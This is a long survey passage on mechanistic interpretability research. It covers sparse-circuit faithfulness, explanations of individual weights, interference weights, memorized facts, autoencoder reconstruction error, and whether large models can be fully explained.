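*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than dense models on two of three tasks, and on the third only some did. Drori measured size in nodes rather than edges, so the difference is not just a result of sparse models having fewer weights to count.

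But some of the circuits did not match what the model does. One task was to continue phrases like "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, "when" for a female name and "is" for a male name. Pruning still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. This suggests that pruning can assemble a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have if there are enough parts to choose from.

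In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people, and pruning used only prompts in which the two had different genders. A circuit can succeed on these prompts by reading the first person's name, or by reading the second person's name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts. Pruning also changed the meaning of individual nodes. For example, one node distinguished questions from statements in a pruned circuit but not in the full model.

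Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori's experiments also set unused nodes to zero, which usually gives smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues do. Using averages might be more faithful, but then even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues say their circuits do not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Their test of necessity gives some protection, but a node could pass it because it matters in the full model for a different reason.

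Yan and colleagues found another problem when they trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 small. On two of four tasks, one of them indirect object identification, removing the circuit barely reduced the model's performance or even improved it. They left out the limit on activations and ranked units by estimated effect instead of training switches, so their experiment did not directly test the original method.

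### Explaining weights one at a time

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took one researcher about a day. At nine weights a day, one person would need more than 400 working years to cover a million weights, even if no circuits overlapped. Covering a whole model therefore requires automation.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated a simpler task, which is to describe when a single weight matters. They remove one MLP weight, record where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model for a short rule that identifies those places. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies:

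recovery = (L<sub>removed</sub> − L<sub>rule</sub>) / (L<sub>removed</sub> − L<sub>original</sub>)

L<sub>removed</sub> is the loss without the weight, and L<sub>rule</sub> is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule applies. A weight passes if recovery is at least 75% and if restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply recovers at most 25%. The rule may apply to at most half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would give full recovery without explaining what the weight does. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model passed with a rule that matches the words "import" and "from".

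The results come from text that the rule-writing model had not seen. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten separate samples.

| Model | Nonzero weights | Passed on one sample | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | about 1% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | about 2% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | all | 9.0% | 1.5% |
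| Pythia-70M (dense) | all | 5.0% | 0.4% |

This is the closest anyone has come to directly counting the explained weights in a language model. The percentages cover only nonzero MLP weights. Including the zeros, which need no explanation, would raise the figure for the sparse code model from 15% to more than 99%.

The 15% figure reflects a weak kind of explanation, because the rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also test each weight separately, so the rules might fail if applied to thousands of weights at once. On the other hand, their rules mostly use a token and its immediate neighbours, so a weight that depends on meaning or on distant context would fail the test even if its role were simple. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always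 had higher pass rates than the dense ones.

The method can also reveal detail missing from a neuron's label. For example, one neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero incoming weights, including separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### Cost and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers and work inefficiently when zeros are scattered among them. Nvidia's H100 performs about 16 times as many operations per second on solid blocks as on other work. Better software could reduce this inefficiency, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to ever match the efficiency of dense ones, and they rule out using this method to build an interpretable frontier model.

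Models trained with few connections have been difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than GPT-2 small has. OpenAI acknowledges in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted even in the existing models.

Other researchers have tried kinds of sparsity that take less compute. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models so that each attention head connects far fewer pairs of positions. A seven-billion-parameter model kept only 0.44% of these connections, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The circuits they extracted from such models had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. The weights remain dense, so the method helps more with seeing where information moves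 than with explaining individual weights.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activations rather than connections. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer but allows only eight to be active at each token. For most of the prompts they examined, a few dozen neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce the prediction, and the median was 12.

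### Bridges to ordinary models

People use dense models, so the value of this work depends partly on whether sparse circuits can explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model with the same number of layers. Before every attention block and MLP, a bridge translates between their activations. If d<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>i</sub> are the dense and sparse activations at point i, training aims for

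f<sub>i</sub>(d<sub>i</sub>) ≈ s<sub>i</sub> and g<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>) ≈ d<sub>i</sub>

where f<sub>i</sub> and g<sub>i</sub> are the two halves of the bridge. It also requires mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, to give the dense model's predictions. A four-layer model has eight blocks and therefore 256 possible mixtures, but training uses only those that switch once.

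The team tested the bridges on two tasks. In the sparse model, they found a channel that records which kind of quote opened a string. They measured how the channel differs between single and double quotes, used the bridge to translate that difference, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close a string with a single quote when it had opened with a double quote. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

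These are preliminary results for two hand-picked channels. They show that the dense model uses the information, but not that it computes the information with the same circuit as the sparse model. Like a transcoder, the sparse model is a replacement trained to imitate the original.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a 416-million-parameter transformer to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The circuits in the dense version and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero had few groups of connections in common, sometimes hardly more than chance would produce. The same attention heads seemed to appear in both, but much of that agreement disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally important heads at random. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a circuit from a sparse model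 also exists in a dense one that does the same task. Sheng and Fu trained these models separately, without bridges, so their result does not show that bridges fail. But even with an accurate bridge, an explained edge is a weight in the sparse model, and the bridge does not identify which of the dense model's weights have the same function.

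## What the unexplained remainder is made of

Every method so far leaves something out, such as the error nodes in a transcoder's graph, the subcomponents nobody could interpret, or the 32 unexplained connections in a sparse model's quote circuit. These leftovers may be noise, which an explanation can omit without loss. They may be ordinary features and circuits that nobody has catalogued yet, which more work with the same methods would reduce. Or they may be structure that current tools cannot represent, however much more of the same work is done. The evidence differs between parts of the remainder.

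### Interference weights

Some of a model's virtual weights, the direct connections between readable units such as features, are most plausibly noise. The units' directions overlap in the residual stream, so almost every pair has a virtual weight, whether or not it is useful. In a stream of 256 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.06 in magnitude. A feature with an activation of 10 then changes the input of an unrelated feature by about 0.6. Connections like this that are useless or harmful are called interference weights.

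*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reports preliminary results from small networks trained to pass many features through a few dimensions. One network, trained twice from different random starting points, had positive useful weights both times, but its interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, many interference weights were as large as useful ones, so deleting small weights wouldn't get rid of interference.

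Turner and colleagues then looked for interference in a trained language model, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million weights. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to stand in for its MLP, and multiplied out every direct connection between inputs, features and logits. The 5,120 inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions in a text.

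| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Inputs to logits through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Inputs to features through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Attention scores between inputs | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104,857,600 |
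| Total | | 331,350,016 |

There are about 114 times as many virtual weights as weights in the model. The virtual weights aren't independent, since they are all computed from the few million numbers in the model and the transcoder.

The team scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's predictions, measured as KL divergence. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, it is

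effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s²p<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>)

where p<sub>j</sub> is the probability that the model gives to token j. Suppose w is 2 and the source has an activation of 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 elsewhere. If p<sub>j</sub> is 0.1 when the source is active, the effectiveness is 0.00018 nats. If p<sub>j</sub> is 0.00001, it is about 9,000 times smaller. A large weight can thus be ineffective because the rest of the model has already ruled out the token it promotes.

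A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Suppose a weight adds 2 to a token's logit, raising its probability to 0.1. Removing the weight raises the loss by 1.91 nats when that token comes next and lowers it by 0.09 nats when it doesn't. The weight is therefore helpful if the token comes next more than about 4.5% of the time.

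The clearest example of interference comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, the top tokens were plausible endings in capitals, with "T" first and "E" second.

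Large weights are misleading in some cases but not all. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text are helpful, because they go to the pieces of Chinese characters that it should predict. Another feature, for line breaks in computer code, gets its largest positive weights from token positions. Position also reaches this feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, so the weights alone make the feature look more dependent on position than it is.

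Turner and colleagues next removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective.

| Share kept | Virtual weights kept | Multiple of the model's 2.9 million weights | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 63 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 34 | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 17 | 0.07 |

Removing some 232 million virtual weights from the expanded model worsens its predictions by about 0.01 nats. Because the team removed these weights all at once, this is strong evidence that much of the expanded model is expendable. The predictions are much worse when only 1% of the virtual weights remain, which is about as many weights as the original model had.

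Removing the expendable weights still leaves too much to read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. The same share of the full set would be 158 million, or 54 times the number of weights in the model. Some of these may have looked helpful by chance, but counting only the statistically clear cases still leaves tens of millions. A looser standard would keep only the weights that supply most of the benefit. The top 2.43% of the sample supplied 90% of it, equivalent to 8 million virtual weights in the full set, and the top 13.6% supplied 99%, equivalent to 45 million. These shares are based on sums of the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they only roughly predict the effect of removing all the others at once.

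Turner and colleagues blame the large number of remaining weights on the basis, the set of units between which they measured connections. A better filter could not remove many more weights, because so many are helpful. Suppose a model has learned that word-ending tokens come before word-beginning tokens, and its vocabulary has 1,000 of the first kind and 2,000 of the second. The rule takes two million virtual weights between individual tokens, all of them useful, but only one connection between the two categories, plus a list of which tokens belong to each. Nobody has yet found units that make a whole language model this simple, and the transcoder that Turner and colleagues used had some polysemantic features. But if they are right about the basis, many of the helpful weights repeat rules that researchers could state briefly.

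These measurements take too much computation for large models. Ten million features form 100 trillion ordered pairs, and estimating one weight's helpfulness takes a lot of text. An approach that needs less computation is to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together. In May 2026 Anthropic tested this on ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw each feature's strongest downstream connections. The connections carry some information, but the score was still closer to chance than to perfect.

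Parameter decomposition doesn't remove the difficulty, because its subcomponents also communicate through the residual stream. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has tested, in a case where the right answer is known, whether such methods separate real connections from interference.

Interference could be harmful even if it is noise. Olah, Turner and Conerly think safety research can probably ignore it, but they are not fully convinced. They mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A connection that is ineffective on ordinary text could be effective on an input built to exploit it.

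### Stored facts

Memorized facts are useful for prediction, so they aren't noise, but there may be no way to explain them that is shorter than listing them. The share of a model they could occupy depends on how much information each weight can store.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun were chosen at random, so a model could not work them out from general knowledge. These details come to about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. After seeing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, or one person's details for every 24 weights. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per weight.

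The models could use the facts to answer questions, so they had not just memorized sentences. They also stored the facts compactly. Rounding each weight to 8 bits, or 256 values, did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits, or 16 values, cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. Much of such a model's knowledge is therefore in the fine detail of its weights, which a verbal description of a neuron leaves out.

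Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which leave a model nothing to learn except the strings themselves. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured

bits memorized = bits in the strings − bits needed to encode them with the model's help

and increased the number of strings until the total stopped rising. Models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. The largest in their table, with 6.9 million weights, held about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

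Estimates vary with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per weight for models that memorized random labels, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier estimates for language models as 2 to 4 bits. These figures measure how much a model can store, not how much of an ordinary model consists of facts. At 3.6 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model such as Meta's Llama 3 could hold about 29 billion bits. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has room for about one bit per 520 tokens and cannot have memorized more than a small part of its training text. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until they are full and then rely more on patterns that many texts share.

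Researchers also don't know how to read a fact from the weights that store it. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. The team reduced the task to five MLP layers that map a first name and surname to the sport with 86% accuracy. It says it mostly failed to reverse-engineer the mechanism, even for this small piece of the model.

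The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognize full names. A neuron could compute ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), which is positive only if both names are present, and then add everything the model knows about Michael Jordan to the residual stream. The team made three predictions from this idea, and all three failed:

- The five layers should work independently, but cutting the connections between them damaged recall.
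- The same neurons should matter for every fact about one person. For nine facts about Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly unrelated to those that mattered for another.
- The neurons that act directly on the answer should do the work of combining the two names. For the median neuron tested, only about 23% of the combining happened in the neuron itself, and earlier layers had done the rest.

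A second hypothesis was that early layers might scramble each combination of first name and surname into a nearly unique code, which later layers look up. The scrambling would be needed because the model's input at the surname is roughly a sum of a part for each name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a neuron that adds up the parts and activates above a threshold for both men must also activate for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the two pairs of names have the same total.

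The layers did break up the sum considerably, but this scrambling was not a separate stage. Information about the sport increased fairly smoothly from layer to layer, and even the early layers treated known names differently from unknown ones. The team also found a neuron that distinguished baseball players from other athletes fairly well. Removing it raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so it accounts for only part of the model's performance on them. On other text, the neuron responded to apparently unrelated things. The results are still consistent with a weak version of the two-stage hypothesis, but the team considers that version very hard to disprove.

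Models use several mechanisms to recall facts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" by adding together several independent contributions, each too weak to be reliable on its own. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, can construct an MLP that stores a given set of facts, but they say it is still unclear how trained models do it. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recall mostly represent related concepts, which makes the process look more orderly but doesn't give the rule that picks out a particular fact.

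In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorized material from general skills without interpreting either. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized text, the loss is sharply curved in a few directions, but these differ from one text to the next. Suppose each of 1,000 memorized texts has a curvature of 100 in its own direction, where the other texts have none, and the direction for a general skill has a curvature of 1 on every text. Averaged over the texts, each memorized direction has a curvature of only 0.1, compared with 1 for the general skill.

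For a weight matrix W, the method finds directions v<sub>j</sub> that account for most of the variation in the incoming activations, and directions u<sub>i</sub> that do the same for the gradients of the loss on the output side. It then splits the matrix into components:

W = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> (u<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>Wv<sub>j</sub>) u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>

with the curvature of each component estimated as λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>, where λ<sub>i</sub> and μ<sub>j</sub> measure the variation along u<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>j</sub>. Merullo and colleagues kept the most curved components until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the others to zero. They did this to two MLP matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights.

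| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit most impaired the model's recall of rarely mentioned facts. Its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while its knowledge of countries' largest cities hardly changed. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model set out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 incorrectly, getting 220 instead of 260.

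The edit shows that reciting text and reasoning about it depend on partly different directions in the same matrices. It does not show what share of the weights stores facts, because it changed only three layers. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.18 nats. Merullo and colleagues caution that a direction with low average curvature could belong to a precise and sophisticated mechanism that the model seldom uses, as may be the case for arithmetic.

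### Rarely used mechanisms

A rarely active mechanism is hard to find even if it is simple. One that activates once per billion tokens would activate about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens used to train the GPT-4 autoencoder. If it lowers the loss by 5 nats each time, it lowers the average loss by five billionths of a nat. Deleting a million such mechanisms would raise the average loss by 0.005 nats, half the increase from removing 70% of the virtual weights in Turner and colleagues' model.

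Autoencoders also tend to miss rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder tested explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of the three found only 3. When some features were much more common than others, every kind found mainly the common ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the recovery rate in that case as 7% to 43%, depending on the kind of autoencoder. These percentages don't apply to language models, because the artificial features were independent of one another and real ones aren't, but the tendency to find common features probably does. An autoencoder can reduce its average error more by improving its reconstruction of a common feature than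 by learning a rare one.

Mechanisms of this sort are a known kind of structure, and there is no reason to think they are harder to understand than others once found. But they are easy to confuse with interference, since both have little average effect. Turner and colleagues could largely rule out this mistake because they measured effectiveness on 537 million tokens, and their model had trained on only 98 million. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, a comparable check of every virtual weight would be impractical, so a filter that keeps only effective weights might remove mechanisms the model uses only in unusual situations.

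### Attention

Neither attribution graphs nor neuron descriptions explain where attention heads attend, yet attention scores account for 105 million of the 331 million virtual weights in Turner and colleagues' model, more than any other kind of connection. Most of these 105 million weights individually have less effect than those that lead directly to the logits.

There is no sign that this part of the remainder involves an unknown kind of mechanism. By 2021, researchers had explained how induction heads choose where to attend, and Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition reduced the attention scores of one layer to 720 pairs of subcomponents. Goodfire points out that parameter decomposition can treat attention and MLPs alike, which researchers have struggled to do with activation-based methods. Researchers still lack an account of attention across a whole large model.

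### Reconstruction error

The best evidence for structure that current tools cannot represent comes from the errors of sparse autoencoders. Gao and colleagues had suggested that part of this error might be unstructured noise. If it were, it would be hard to predict from the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite. They studied autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and split each activation x into three parts:

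x = x̂ + Bx + n

Here x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and B is the matrix that best predicts the error, x − x̂, from x. Bx is the linear error, and the rest, n, is the nonlinear error. The linear part was typically about half of the error, though it ranged from 15% to 72%. The size of the error was easier to predict than the error itself, and a linear formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in size.

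Features that the autoencoder has not learned should produce linear error. If a feature is missing, the error contains that feature's direction multiplied by its activation, and a linear formula can estimate the activation from x. Larger autoencoders had less linear error, but in the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error hardly changed as autoencoders grew, as long as the number of active features stayed the same.

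Suppose a small autoencoder leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, half of it linear and half nonlinear. If a larger one halves the linear part, 15% remains unexplained, and two thirds of that is nonlinear. Training ever larger autoencoders would remove at most the linear half of the original error. In some other layers the nonlinear part shrank somewhat, so this limit may not be general.

The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. They then trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These gaps are small, so the nonlinear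 part may still contain some ordinary features.

A slower, more accurate method of choosing which existing features to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the model predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error, depending on the part, so some of it may come from errors that earlier layers pass on.

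Later research supports the explanation of the linear part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes autoencoders trained only on clinical text, so that all their features could be used for medical material. On such text, their errors were smaller than those of general autoencoders, and a larger share of the error was nonlinear. The specialized autoencoders had evidently learned features that the general ones lacked. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a circuit study of a small Pythia model in which removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. This is further evidence that reconstruction errors contain information the model uses.

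The nonlinear part has no settled explanation. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that need several dimensions, such as a circle. The modular-addition model represents numbers this way, and researchers have found circular representations in ordinary language models too. An autoencoder whose features are single directions needs many of them to cover a circle, each responding to a short arc. Adding more features then reduces the error slightly but reveals nothing new, and it uses up features that could have gone to rare concepts. It is still unknown how much of the nonlinear error such shapes cause. If they cause much of it, researchers already understand the kind of structure involved and need a tool that can detect it.

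## Whether a complete account of a large model is possible

Better tools may yet account for the nonlinear error and the other leftovers, but some researchers doubt that any tool could give a complete account of a large model. The case against it has three premises, which different researchers have defended:

1. What a large model knows and can do is too complicated to compress into anything a person could hold in mind.
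2. Methods that work on small models leave more unexplained in large ones.
3. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network, and the usual tests cannot choose between them.

### Whether a short explanation can exist

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), defend the first premise by comparing the size of a model with the size of an explanation. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, whereas an explanation that someone can take in at once is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so the model is at least a billion times larger. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably use it to build a far smaller model, and nobody would have needed the large one. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine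 whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

A compressed explanation also tends to lose unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and that these situations are often the dangerous ones. They recommend studying models the way meteorologists study the weather, through large-scale patterns instead of individual molecules. Hendrycks helped develop a method of that kind, so he has a stake in this advice. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers can read every weight in a model and repeat any of its computations exactly, whereas nobody can measure every molecule in the atmosphere.

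The argument is strong against a paragraph-length explanation, but a long explanation can be useful if people can search it. Gemma 3 27B, the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, has about 1.3 million MLP neurons. A catalogue with 30 words on each neuron would be about 40 million words long, roughly the length of the printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 2,700 hours. Nobody could remember it all, but someone investigating one kind of behaviour would need only the relevant entries. People already maintain operating systems and airliners that no single person fully understands.

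Unlike encyclopaedia entries, however, the parts of a model interact, so a catalogue of them could answer many questions well without guaranteeing any of the answers. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defends full understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A commenter there argues that answering even one question with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would change the answer, which means accounting for the whole model. The commenter had once hoped that well-supported answers without proof would be enough, but now thinks that self-repair and heads that work against the right answer make even these hard to get.

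Another reply to the size argument is that a model's general machinery may be compressible even if its facts are not. A program that looks up telephone numbers might have ten lines of code and a directory with a million entries. Anyone who has read the ten lines understands the program without needing an explanation of each number. Models can store a few bits of memorized information per weight, so a large part of those terabytes could be such a directory. Merullo and colleagues' edit, which damaged recitation far more than logical reasoning, suggests that memorized content and general machinery are at least partly separable.

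But even very small networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, which the Alignment Research Center trained on algorithmic tasks that require no facts about the world. The largest one that the centre believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Its researchers put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights but did not fully understand it.

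This suggests that the length of the explanation is not the only obstacle. Hilton thinks the problem is partly that researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models, preferring to understand very complex ones partially. Tiny networks may also be unusually difficult for their size, because a network with few neurons may have to use each weight for several purposes, whereas a larger one has room for separate parts.

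### Whether larger models are harder to explain

To support the second premise, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Researchers spent months finding a group of neurons that seemed to carry out one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those neurons did worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

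Other measurements support this. Anthropic's transcoders reproduced Claude 3.5 Haiku less accurately than they reproduced an 18-layer research model, and larger Gemma 3 models need more neurons for each token. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, adds that the damage from inserting a single autoencoder understates the problem, because studying a circuit of autoencoder features requires inserting autoencoders at several layers at once, which could degrade the model further.

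Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. The gap could widen even while explanations improve, if capabilities improve faster.

These results show that particular methods do worse on larger models, but the methods themselves might be the cause. Much of the apparent complexity could come from dividing a model into the wrong units. Cammarata is the most prominent defender of this view, and the best evidence for it comes from the improved versions of InceptionV1. Cammarata also reports similar results for neurons in language models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. If that holds up, larger models have more neurons to describe, but the average neuron is no harder to describe.

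Tigges and colleagues list three findings that would have shown neurons to be the wrong unit:

- Single neurons rarely have an identifiable role.
- A neuron responds to such varied things that no short description covers them.
- Descriptions are too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

Their tests favoured neurons on all three counts, though in only one model. The tests leave open a fourth possibility, that each neuron is easy to describe but the model's behaviour depends mostly on how hundreds of thousands of them combine. In that case, a better unit would do little to simplify the model as a whole, even though it made each part simpler.

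Cammarata is also more hopeful about a complete account. He proposes studying neurons and circuits directly, as biologists might study cells, with AI agents running experiments at a scale people could not manage. If agents can do this, the months of work on Chinchilla are weak evidence about the future, because they show how long the job took people with the tools of 2023.

### Several explanations for one network

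The third premise would be a problem even for a small model and a team with unlimited time. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler steps. For example, both of these formulas are correct:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

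The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, with 18 connections. It is small enough to search exhaustively, which the team did in two ways.

First, they removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 remaining circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. Then they looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

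The other search started from two candidate formulas and looked for neurons that might compute their intermediate steps. A match required that replacing a neuron's activation with the one from another input change the output exactly as the formula predicted. The team found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. Most of these explanations are incompatible with each other because they differ on which steps the network performs or where it performs them.

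As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Networks that computed more logic functions at once had fewer explanations, but the trend was not statistically significant beyond four functions. Large language models are very wide and also perform a vast number of tasks, so these experiments do not show which effect would be stronger in them.

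Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the same test.

Some methods also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could still predict, to some extent, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Random weights scramble the input but preserve some information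 about which words it contains, which the classifier can use.

Researchers can guard against such false discoveries by running the same analysis on randomized versions of the network. If a trained model scores higher than all 20 randomized versions, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This check is easy to run, and it would catch many explanations like those Heap and colleagues obtained from untrained transformers. It doesn't help with Méloux and colleagues' network, which really does compute XOR, because the question there is how the network computes it.

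Redundancy is one cause of that difficulty. For example, a model might have two neurons, A and B, that are both active whenever a sentence is a question, with either one enough to make the model add a question mark. The table shows whether each of three explanations predicts a question mark after such a sentence.

| Experiment | "A causes it" | "B causes it" | "Either is enough" | Actual result |
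|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove A | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remove both | No | No | No | No |

A circuit made of only A or only B passes the usual test of faithfulness, because the model still works when everything outside the circuit is removed. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, since the two are equally simple and both are wrong. Identifying the correct explanation requires the full set of experiments.

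*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a general definition. Let q be a question about the network, such as what happens if someone removes A, and let D measure how far apart two answers are. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one permitted candidate has the lowest error. If at least one candidate is correct on every question, including any added later, adding questions can eliminate rivals but never create them. Researchers who test only whether a circuit works in isolation ask too few questions to identify a single explanation.

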